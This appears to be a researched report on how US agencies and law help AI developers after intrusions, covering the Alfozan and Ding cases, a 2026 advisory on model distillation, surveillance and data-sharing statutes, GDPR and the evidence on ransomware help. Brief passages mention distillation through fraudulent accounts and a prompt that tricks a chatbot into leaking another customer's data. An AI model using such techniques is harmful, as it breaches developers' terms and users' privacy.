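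Senior officials presented the case as a matter of national security. On the day of Alfozan's first court appearance, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the case underscored the importance of winning the "global super intelligence race" and praised President Trump for creating a task force on the subject. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". The charge itself concerns only intercepting conversations and carries a maximum sentence of five years.

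By November prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to the Hindustan Times. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. At the same hearing Parker said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Prosecutors may reconcile the two statements by distinguishing having such material from stealing it. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that they had also objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

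The referral led to a quick arrest and a search that OpenAI had no power to carry out itself. It also let officials with their own policies to promote describe the case to the public before the evidence was in. Alfozan suffered most from this, spending more than six weeks in jail suspected of spying, which prosecutors had not charged and could not support at the time.

### Other cases in which a developer went to the FBI

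Google had handled the case of Linwei Ding in a similar way. Ding was a software engineer who worked on the data centres where Google trains AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. Google first noticed some of the uploads in December 2023. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* gives the prosecutors' account of what followed. An internal investigator confronted Ding, who said he had uploaded the files as a record of his work. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned, and Google learned that he had presented one of the start-ups to investors in China.

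The FBI entered the case after that. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company investigated and then "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". The referral may have been quick once Google had investigated, but it came at least half a year after the last upload, too late for the FBI to prevent the theft. The FBI arrested Ding in 2024, and he was convicted in January 2026.

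The FBI obtained warrants to search Ding's house and his Google Cloud account. Google was both the victim, which had reported the case voluntarily, and the company that stored the account. A warrant is a good way to keep those roles separate, because a judge, rather than the victim, approves the search of the customer's account.

Developers also call for help with physical threats. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported. He faces state and federal charges. Few people would argue that a company should handle such an attack alone, and investigators who help have little reason to examine the company's models or its users' data.

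### The September 2026 advisory on copying models

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and it involved no break-in to anyone's network. A company can distil a rival's model by sending it very large numbers of questions through ordinary accounts and keeping the replies. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objects to its use in breach of the developers' terms, through resellers that hide where requests come from and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams.

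The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Ministry of Commerce said the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

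The developers had complained first. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba were behind another campaign, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic's accusations therefore involve four of the six companies.

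In April 2026 the White House publicly accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). It promised to share information with developers and help work out best practices. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. Commentators in Lawfare compared these steps to the ineffective measures the United States had used during twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. The agencies' advisory came more than six months after Anthropic's February report.

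This order of events suggests that the agencies were acting at least partly on what the companies had told them. The agencies also seem to have added information of their own. Each developer can see only the requests sent to its own models, but the agencies described campaigns across several developers' models and matched them to particular Chinese products. For example, they wrote that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The lists do not show whether the matches came from the developers' pooled logs, from intelligence or from both. If they came from pooled logs, the developers could have done the same work among themselves, although competitors may find it easier to trust an agency with such data than each other.

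Developers must carry out all the recommended defences themselves. The agencies advise them to look for suspicious prompts and accounts, share information with cloud providers and other developers, and "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distillation. eSecurity Planet points out that a business making heavy but honest use of a model can produce some of the same signals as distillation, so a developer that follows the advice carelessly could give a paying customer worse answers without telling them. Sharing information between companies may also let more people see records of what users asked. It is unclear whether the advisory has reduced the copying.

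Hugging Face had used Z.AI's model two months earlier to investigate its intrusion. It ran the downloaded weights on its own machines and sent Z.AI nothing, so it took no obvious risk with its data. Even so, an American agency was now warning the public about a company whose model had helped an American-based victim when the commercial models would not.

### Common features and reporting bias

In every case where the record identifies who noticed the problem, the company did. Hugging Face detected the agent, OpenAI's staff found the recorder, Google spotted Ding's uploads, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported the copying of their models. The FBI, however, says it often contacts victims before they know of any problem. Both may be true, because a case that begins with a warning drawn from secret intelligence is less likely to become public. The agency may not want to reveal how it knew, and the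 company may not want to admit that it had missed the intruder.

Agencies are known to have helped only late in the response, by making arrests, searching homes and accounts, and publicly blaming foreign companies. No published account describes agency staff working inside a developer's network, copying its disks or helping to evict an intruder. These incidents therefore provide good evidence about the least intrusive kind of cooperation, telling an agency what happened, but almost none about the kinds that could expose users' conversations on a large scale.

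These cases also provide little evidence about foreign intelligence services, the attackers against whom an agency should be most useful. OpenAI believed that its 2023 hacker was acting alone, Hugging Face's intruder was an American company's software, and prosecutors have said they know of no evidence that Alfozan worked for a foreign government. Ding took secrets to benefit Chinese companies, but he was an employee with a badge and a login. The agencies allege only that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. No public case yet involves a foreign intelligence service hacking into a leading AI developer and an agency helping to remove it. Such intrusions may not have happened, or nobody may have detected them, or the victims and the agencies may have kept quiet.

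How each case became public affects what can be learned from it. Prosecutors publish complaints and indictments, so calls to the FBI that end in an arrest are much more visible than those that lead to a useful warning or to nothing. The 2023 breach is known only because two people told a newspaper about it, about fifteen months after OpenAI told its staff. Other developers may also have decided not to call the FBI, without anyone leaking it. If so, developers are less willing to call than the public record suggests. An agency's misuse of a victim's data would be at least as hard to see, since the agency would have no reason to announce it and the company might never find out.

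Most of the published accounts come from parties with something to gain. OpenAI described the recorder case as an example of how AI can help with security threats, and officials used it to promote the administration's policies. Hugging Face had good commercial reasons to show that it had responded quickly and openly. The dates and court filings are still fairly reliable because other parties can check them. The companies' and agencies' assessments of their own performance are less reliable, and no independent body has published a review of what the agency did in any of these cases.

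## What the law lets an agency see, do and keep

An agency that helps with an intrusion needs legal authority for each thing it does. US law has one set of rules for watching traffic as it crosses a network, another for receiving stored files, and another for entering a machine without the owner's permission. These rules mostly restrict what a company may hand over and what an agency may take. They contain much less about what the agency may later do with data a company has volunteered.

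### Watching an intruder on the network

The main law on monitoring an intruder in real time is the Wiretap Act of 1968. Its central provision, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes intercepting other people's communications a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but lists exceptions.

One exception lets a communications provider intercept, use and disclose messages where this is "a necessary incident" to protecting its own rights or property. It also covers the provider's employees and agents, so a private response firm working for a developer can probably rely on it. FBI agents generally need another legal basis, because they work for the government and conduct their own investigation.

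An agency may also monitor a communication if one party to it has agreed beforehand. Employers commonly get this agreement from staff through a warning on the login screen. An intruder who comes in through a back door never sees the warning, and a company whose machines only relay the intruder's traffic may not be a party to the communication. Until 2001, the law could therefore protect a hacker's communications from police monitoring even when the victim had asked for it.

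Congress added an exception for computer trespassers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. An agency may intercept an intruder's communications without a court order if the computer's owner authorises it. The agency must be conducting a lawful investigation, have reasonable grounds to believe that the communications will be relevant to that investigation, and avoid intercepting anyone else's communications.

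At a chatbot company, it is hard to intercept an intruder's communications without collecting other people's. A tap on a server that handles thousands of conversations would collect all of them, so technicians would first have to isolate the intruder's connections. If the intruder is using a customer's stolen account, technicians would also have to separate the intruder's messages from the customer's.

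The exception covers only trespassers, whom the U.S. Code defines as people who enter a computer without authorisation. The definition excludes anyone the owner knows to have an existing contract for access. An engineer who steals files from his employer is therefore not a trespasser, and a subscriber whom a developer suspects of copying its model through an ordinary account is very probably not one either. Because the exclusion depends on what the owner knows, an unidentified intruder still counts as a trespasser. That would probably have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it did not know that another AI company's software was inside its systems. However, the definition refers to "a person", and it is uncertain whether it applies to an AI agent.

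Investigators who want only the addresses at each end of a connection, not its contents, can ask a court for a weaker kind of order. According to a U.S. Department of Justice manual on electronic surveillance, a prosecutor must certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a current criminal investigation.

### Handing over stored conversations and account records

Most of the data an agency wants after an intrusion is already stored on disks and in logs. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs which of that data a service provider may disclose voluntarily. Its main rule, the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, applies to services offered to the public and treats the contents of communications differently from records about customers, such as names and login times.

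A provider may not knowingly disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies. It may give records to any private party, including a response firm, but needs an exception to give them to a government body. A developer that hires a private firm to study its login records therefore faces fewer restrictions under this Act than one that sends the same records to the FBI.

In an intrusion, the most useful exception covers disclosures "necessarily incident" to protecting the provider's rights or property. It applies to both contents and records. A developer could use it to give the FBI the messages an intruder sent through a hijacked account, since these help show how he got in and what he took. Handing over every conversation on a server because some might matter would be much harder to justify. The exception also concerns the provider's own rights or property, so wanting to help the agency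 protect other companies is a weak basis for using it.

The remaining exceptions are narrower. A provider may disclose contents with the consent of the sender or the recipient. It may give the police contents that it came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, it may disclose whatever relates to the emergency to any government body. The theft of a model's weights would not normally count as such an emergency, however valuable the weights were. The Attorney General has to tell Congress each year how many accounts were involved in emergency disclosures, but the Act requires no such count for disclosures that companies make to protect themselves. It is possible that nobody outside the agencies and the companies knows how often companies make those disclosures.

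It is unclear how far these rules protect conversations with a chatbot. Congress wrote them for email and for companies that stored and processed other firms' data. The rule for storage and processing services covers contents only if the provider holds them solely to provide those services and has no authority to access them to provide any other service. A developer whose terms let it read conversations to improve its models might fall outside that rule. It could also argue that it is the intended recipient of whatever a user types, so its own consent would be enough for disclosure. Many users would be surprised that the company could waive their privacy in this way. A cautious developer would assume that the Act applies, because users can sue over unlawful disclosures.

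*Privacy*, part of a legal guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes disclosure of the contents of communications as strictly regulated. It cites a California case in which the court refused to let a civil subpoena override the rule. The government can compel disclosure with a search warrant, and under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, it needs one for messages that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. The statute's text allows lesser orders for older messages, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails regardless of their age.

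These rules do little to restrict the agency once it has the data. The rule on voluntary disclosure binds the provider and does not limit how the agency uses the data or how long it keeps it. Other laws and the agency's internal rules apply, but a developer that wants its users' conversations used only for incident response has to get the agency to agree to that before handing them over.

Letting an agency direct the search also creates a risk. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and does not generally apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. If agents tell the company which users' conversations to open, a court may treat the company as acting for the government and question the lack of a warrant.

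### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies complained for years that these older laws made it risky to warn the government, or each other, about attacks. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, known in Washington as "CISA 2015" and distinct from the agency CISA, which took that name later. The Act lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures even if another law would otherwise forbid it. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act gives the government no power to monitor a private network. It authorises a company to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and a hired firm to do so with the company's written consent.

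What an agency may see, do and keep depends on what counts as an indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limit the term to information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a security flaw, a way of defeating a security control, an attacker's means of controlling a machine remotely, and the harm an incident has caused. A description of stolen data can therefore be an indicator, but not every stolen file is one. A user's message can also qualify. For example, a prompt that tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data describes a way of defeating a security control.

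Model copying fits the definition badly. The agencies' September 2026 advisory described campaigns run through ordinary accounts in breach of the developers' terms, but the Act excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. A developer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover business terms, or that using fraudulent accounts involves more than breaking a contract. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he would still like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

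Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information that is not directly related to the threat, and remove what it finds. It may use software for this. The duty covers only information that the company "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal and about a specific individual. This test is reasonable for a list of fifty internet addresses, but it offers less protection for a log with a million lines of users' text, because a company can easily not know what the log contains.

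In return, the Act protects the company from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that comply with it. When the company shares with the federal government, it generally gets this protection only if it uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, today through CISA. Follow-up discussions of an indicator it has already sent are also covered. A company may send an indicator directly to the FBI or the NSA, but normally without the same protection. The Act also exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange indicators, which matters to AI developers that want to share information about an attacker.

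The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts threat indicators that companies give the government from federal and state public-records laws. The NSA could already refuse to disclose its dealings with Google under the National Security Agency Act of 1959, but the 2015 Act lets every agency withhold indicators. It does not cover everything else in an agency's file, such as an agreement setting out what agency staff may do on a company's network.

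When an indicator arrives through the Homeland Security channel, the Act requires the department to pass it on automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the FBI to the Justice Department. The agencies may apply privacy controls that delay or modify an indicator on the way only if the heads of all the departments have agreed to those controls. Even if a developer chooses to deal with CISA because it is a civilian agency, the developer's indicators may still reach the NSA within moments.

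Federal agencies may use indicators for cybersecurity and to identify the source of a threat. Agencies may also use them to respond to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, to deal with serious threats to children, and to investigate and prosecute related offences. The Act separately permits their use in cases of computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. An AI developer may well want its indicators used to help convict someone who stole its research. The Act's limits on use are still fairly loose, since "serious economic harm" could describe many events that have nothing to do with hacking.

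Regulators may not use an indicator to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform rules about the security of computer systems. The Act required the government to write privacy guidelines that limit how long agencies keep indicators and provide for destroying personal information once an agency knows the information has no permitted use.

### Is the Act in force?

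The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it expires after 11 December unless Congress renews it. Congress gave it a ten-year term, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended the shutdown (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, 2025). It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

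President Trump signed the next renewal of CISA 2015 on 3 February. The lawyer Jacqueline Brown explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that it ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the first lapse. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that Congress changed only the expiry date, not the definitions or conditions. The current extension, which runs through December, came in a stopgap funding bill. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported on the bill as it went to the president, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) gives the extension's exact end date.

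The House has voted for a longer renewal in Section 1706 of its annual defence bill, which would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to offer voluntary technical help to companies that use shared indicators. The Senate has been stuck on the defence bill since July. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap funding bill. The White House has suggested a stopgap until 31 March, but Congress had not settled on a plan when lawmakers returned from Thanksgiving, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

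Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a standalone long-term renewal. He wants it to include a provision barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That demand has little to do with what happens to an intrusion victim's data. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. Before the election, Roll Call suggested that a Democratic majority might negotiate a version that takes account of AI.

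A lapse matters less than industry's letters suggest. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* says that companies can often keep sharing without the Act, because many disclosures were lawful before it existed. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. According to Federal News Network, business groups were worried specifically about Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws, because it relies on the Act's protections.

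Indicators shared before the Act expires stay protected afterwards, but a developer that discovers an intruder on 12 December might have no protection for anything new it shares. Congress could again renew the Act retroactively, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that during an incident.

### The civil-liberties objections

The 2015 Act had a forerunner, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, or CISPA. Representatives Mike Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger introduced it in 2011. The House passed versions in 2012 and 2013, but the Obama administration threatened to veto both, and the Senate never voted on either.

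EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) opposed CISPA. The bill would have overridden every privacy law for a loosely defined class of information and let companies send that information directly to the NSA. The original version let the government use the information for "national security", a purpose broad enough to cover most of what an intelligence agency does. The sponsors replied that sharing was voluntary and that the bill was about malicious code and gave no authority for surveillance. But they accepted narrower definitions in 2012 and dropped national security as a permitted use in 2013.

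Edward Snowden's disclosures had made the public much warier of the NSA by the time Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein brought forward the 2015 bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 1. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, cast the only vote against it and called it "a surveillance bill by another name". He argued that it would do little to stop sophisticated attackers and that its protections for personal information were too weak.

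The groups' objections overlapped with his. EFF disliked the vague definitions and broad immunity, and said information sharing would not fix the causes of the big breaches of the time, which were unencrypted files, outdated servers and staff who clicked on bad links. CDT objected to the automatic flow of data to the NSA and to the use of that data in ordinary criminal cases. The ACLU feared the government would use indicators to pursue whistleblowers, since the permitted uses included espionage offences and prosecutors have used the espionage laws to charge people who leaked to journalists.

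Burr and Feinstein replied that companies could decline to share, had to remove personal information first and would send the rest to a civilian department. In its report on the U.S. bill, the committee called the liability protection "narrowly tailored" and wrote that it did not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Industry thought stricter privacy duties would defeat the bill's purpose. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed Senator Dean Heller's amendment, which would have required federal agencies to remove information they "reasonably believed" to be personal, not just information they knew was personal. The coalition argued that companies were unlikely to take part without secure legal protection.

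Several objections changed the text, though usually less than the critics wanted.

| Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Companies could send data straight to the NSA with full protection | Homeland Security became the main entry point, but automatic forwarding to the Defense Department stayed |
| Agencies could use indicators against violent crime in general | The sponsors dropped the category of violent felonies and kept specific threats of death, injury and economic harm |
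| Companies' "countermeasures" could damage other people's computers | The Act excludes measures that break into or substantially harm a system without its owner's consent |
| The bill created a new exemption from public-records law | The sponsors dropped the new exemption but kept indicators secret under an existing one |
| Companies should remove personal information wherever feasible (Wyden's amendment) | The Senate rejected it, 41 to 55 |
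| Agencies should remove what they reasonably believe to be personal (Heller's amendment) | The Senate rejected it, 47 to 49 |
| The definition of a threat was too loose (Senator Al Franken's amendment) | The Senate rejected it, 35 to 60 |

The House had been more sympathetic on two points. In April 2015 it passed two information-sharing bills and then combined them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (2015). The combined bill had a part on sharing with agencies "other than the Department of Defense or the National Security Agency", and another that made the federal government liable for violations of privacy or civil liberties. Burr and Feinstein's bill, the *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), had sections on protecting companies from liability and overseeing the government, but no equivalent right to sue the government.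 Congress also left that right out of the final Act, which it passed in December 2015 as part of a large spending bill.

The Act creates no surveillance programme, as its sponsors said, but its critics were right about where the data goes and how many purposes it can serve. The critics lost on personal information, and that matters more for a chatbot company, which stores its users' private writing, than it did for the banks and retailers of 2015.

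### Entering machines without an invitation

An agency with a warrant does not need the victim's agreement. In early 2021 hackers, including a group that Microsoft linked to China, used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small malicious program that lets an intruder send commands to a server through a web address. Many owners removed the shells after Microsoft published fixes in March, but hundreds remained in the United States, apparently because their owners did not know about them or could not remove them.

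On 9 April the FBI obtained a warrant from a federal court in Houston. Its agents used the intruders' passwords to connect to each shell, copied the shell as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation four days later. Most of the servers' owners had not known that anything was wrong when the FBI entered their machines. After the announcement, the FBI tried to tell them by email where it could find an address, and otherwise through their internet providers.

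The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Judges can normally authorise searches only within their own district. An amendment in effect since December 2016 lets one judge authorise remote searches in a hacking investigation when the damaged computers are in five or more districts. The rule permits agents to "seize or copy" electronic information, and the government treated deleting a shell as a seizure.

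The FBI used this power with restraint. According to the Justice Department, the FBI did not fix the underlying flaws or look for other malicious software, so an intruder could still have been on an owner's network afterward. There is no public sign that agents read anyone's email. But the restraint came from the terms of the warrant and the method the FBI chose, and the owners had no chance to object beforehand. Deleting a file on a stranger's server could also have broken something, and the FBI would have been responsible for a machine whose setup it did not know.

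An AI developer with an infected mail server could have been among those owners. The five-district rule would not cover an intrusion confined to one developer in one place, but the FBI could seek an ordinary warrant to search the company's premises or data held by its cloud provider. A developer that declines to invite an agency in can decide what to share voluntarily, but a judge may still give the agency access to particular data or machines. Foreign intelligence collection under Section 702 follows different rules and needs no individual warrant.

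### One intrusion and four kinds of data

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password at a chatbot company, installs malware and reaches a server that stores conversations. The company has the malware's fingerprint, the internet addresses the intruder used, messages between employees, and the conversations on the server. The table assumes that the 2015 Act is in force and that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations.

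| Data | Basis for sharing | Possible recipients | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware fingerprint | The 2015 Act | Any company or agency | Companies may use it for defence, agencies for any purpose the Act permits |
| Intruder's internet addresses | The 2015 Act, or protection of the company's property if they come from customer records | Any company or agency | As for the fingerprint, if shared under the Act |
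| Employees' messages | The company's control of its internal systems, or the 2015 Act for a message that carried the attack | Anyone the company chooses, within its contracts and employment law | Any lawful use, unless the company has agreed limits or the Act applies |
| Users' conversations | The user's consent, protection of the company's property, or another narrow exception | A response firm or agency, but only for the parts the exception covers | Any lawful use, unless the company has agreed limits |

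The fingerprint identifies a file and contains nothing about a person, so the company could easily share it even if the Act lapsed. Sending it to CISA makes sense if the company wants others to be warned quickly. The company can attach conditions when it shares the fingerprint with another company, and the Act requires the recipient to follow those that are lawful.

Internet addresses need more care, because an intruder often works through someone else's hijacked device, and the address may lead the FBI to a family whose router was taken over. The company does not have to remove that address, because it is still directly related to the threat. But most of the addresses in a complete login log belong to ordinary customers, so the company should share only the intruder's entries.

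The company has more freedom to share employees' messages than its staff may expect. The ban on voluntary disclosure covers only services offered to the public, so it does not apply to an internal system. If an outside company hosts the messages, the developer can usually consent to disclosure as the customer. The 2015 Act's use limits cover indicators, such as the phishing message that captured the engineer's password, but not the later discussion in which colleagues speculate about who was careless. If the company gives the FBI the whole channel, agents could use that discussion in an unrelated investigation of an employee. The company would also want to remove any advice from its lawyers before sharing the channel.

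Sharing users' conversations needs the most justification. The 2015 Act lets the company share the text of a malicious prompt. To protect its property, the company may also be able to share an exchange that the intruder conducted through a customer's account. It has no comparable reason to hand over the other conversations on the server, even though the intruder may have copied all of them. A count of the stolen conversations and a description of their contents would normally be enough for the agency. If investigators need to read particular conversations, it is safer for the company to preserve them and for the investigators to seek a warrant. A general privacy-policy clause in which users agree to disclosures to the authorities probably does not amount to consent for every conversation.

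US law limits how an agency can use the fingerprint, which is hardly private, but the agency's use of volunteered conversations depends mostly on other laws, internal policy and whatever the company negotiated. A written agreement is most useful for data that the 2015 Act does not cover.

### European users' data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to a developer based in California if some of its users are in the European Union. American law generally lets a company share data unless a law forbids it, but the GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. The phrase "notwithstanding any other law" in an American statute does not remove that requirement.

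The malware fingerprint is still easy to share, since it is not personal data. An internet address can be personal data, as the EU's highest court held in 2016, but the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so a company can usually share an attacker's address if this is necessary and proportionate. Messages between employees in Europe are personal data too, so the company has much less freedom with them than it has in the United States. Users' conversations are even harder to share, because many reveal something about a user's health, politics or sex life. For such data, the company needs a further ground besides legitimate interest, from a short list that includes explicit consent and the need to defend a legal claim.

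Sending any of this personal data to an American agency also transfers it out of the EU, which requires separate justification. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a US warrant for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the company may have another ground for the transfer. A developer with neither could be held in contempt of court in the United States for withholding the conversations, or fined in Europe up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for handing them over.

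## Measured benefits of government help

Most published figures on whether government agencies reduce the harm from intrusions concern ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Ransomware is easier to study than espionage because the criminals tell the victim about the attack, and the victim can add up the ransom and the days of lost work. A spy who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the victim may never learn of the theft.

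### Early warnings

Through its Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, CISA warns organisations that an intruder seems to be inside their network, ideally before the intruder encrypts anything. DeGrazia, who interviewed Dave Stern of CISA, reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA sent more than 4,300 of these warnings between late 2022 and August 2025, potentially preventing an estimated $9 billion in economic damage.

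The count of warnings is probably reliable, because CISA only has to count its own messages. The $9 billion figure, about $2.1 million per warning, came with no explanation of how it was calculated. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), an extortion or ransomware incident disclosed by the attacker cost the victim an average of $5.08 million. At that average, roughly four in ten warnings must have stopped an attack outright for the $9 billion figure to be right. This is possible, since the intruders were apparently preparing an attack, but outsiders cannot check how many recipients acted in time or would have caught the intruder anyway.

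One of CISA's more specific claims looks too strong. CISA wrote that early alerts prevented encryption in at least 154 healthcare organisations in 2023, but HIPAA Journal gives 154 as the number it warned. Every warning seems to have been counted as a success, although HIPAA Journal also reported that some of the scheme's warnings arrived after the files had been encrypted. The same article credits one early warning with preventing an estimated $350 million attack on a mass transport organisation. A few estimates of that size could make up much of the $9 billion.

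A warning may arrive after intruders have already taken control of a network. Stern said that CISA can notify a victim in less than an hour and usually does so on the day it receives a tip, but a skilled ransomware crew can take control within eight or nine minutes of getting in. A same-day warning can still be useful because the crew may need hours or days more to find and copy what it wants. Some recipients lose that time because they suspect the caller is a scammer.

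Experiments on telling people about flaws in their systems suggest that warnings can work. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a study of 129 organisations, reviews this earlier research. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, operators who received a notice fixed it faster than a control group. Another study found that notices to direct contacts improved the rate of repair but repeating them did not. In other tests, emails to website owners reached few of them and had modest effects. News of a live intruder is more alarming than news of a flaw, so CISA's warnings may well work better than these notices did, provided they reach someone who can act on them. There seems to be no comparable experiment on CISA's scheme.

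### Decryption keys

The FBI's operation against the ransomware gang Hive is a well-documented case of an agency giving victims help they could not have bought. Hive supplied its software to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept 80% of each ransom. In July 2022 an FBI team in Tampa got into Hive's servers. With a court's authority, the team operated as an affiliate would and generated decryption keys itself, as section chief Bryan Smith explained in The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023). Over seven months the FBI gave more than 300 keys to organisations under attack and another 1,000 to earlier victims. It also warned a few organisations before the gang had encrypted anything.

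The Justice Department (2023) announced that the operation had saved victims from having to pay $130 million "in ransom demanded". Smith described the same sum as payments prevented, which is a stronger claim because many victims refuse to pay. Hive took just over $100 million in about nineteen months, according to the official press release reprinted in *Justice Department Thwarts ‘Hive’ Ransomware Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023), so the gang probably would not have collected another $130 million from the victims the FBI helped. Smith, however, called the figure conservative because it leaves out what victims spend on lawyers and response firms. The keys probably saved a large sum, but nobody has published a good estimate.

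The FBI could also see every victim from inside Hive's servers. It compared that list with the reports it had received and found that only 20% to 25% of victims had reported the attack. This is better evidence than a survey, which misses victims who prefer not to answer, but it covers just one gang. Former agents and officials told Axios that the reporting rate was much higher than they had expected.

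An agency may also hold back help to protect an investigation. In 2021 the FBI reportedly withheld a decryption key for nearly three weeks from victims of an attack through the software company Kaseya, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Smith said that before releasing keys the bureau considers whether doing so would expose its operation or prevent it from acting against the criminals. In Hive's case it decided that the benefit to victims outweighed those concerns. The FBI later offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims of another gang, Blackcat, according to the Justice Department.

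These keys would do little for an AI developer whose model weights had been stolen. A key restores files that the victim can no longer open, but the developer would normally still have its weights and be worried about the thief's copy. Hive's affiliates also copied data before encrypting it and threatened to publish it, and the FBI's keys did not protect victims from that threat.

### Breach costs with and without the police

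The most widely quoted evidence that involving law enforcement saves money comes from IBM, which sells security products and services. IBM sponsors and publishes an annual survey in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at about 600 organisations that have had a data breach. Ponemon asks those hit by ransomware whether they involved law enforcement. The results are in ITPro's *IBM* for 2023, IBM (2024) and The Consulting Report's *IBM Report Reveals Significant Rise in Global Data Breach Costs in 2024* for 2024, and IBM's own report for 2025.

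| Report | Organisations studied | Ransomware victims that involved police | Average cost compared with victims that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 553 | 63% | $470,000 lower |
| 2024 | 604 | 52% | Nearly $1 million lower, excluding any ransom |
| 2025 | 600 | 40% | No new figure |

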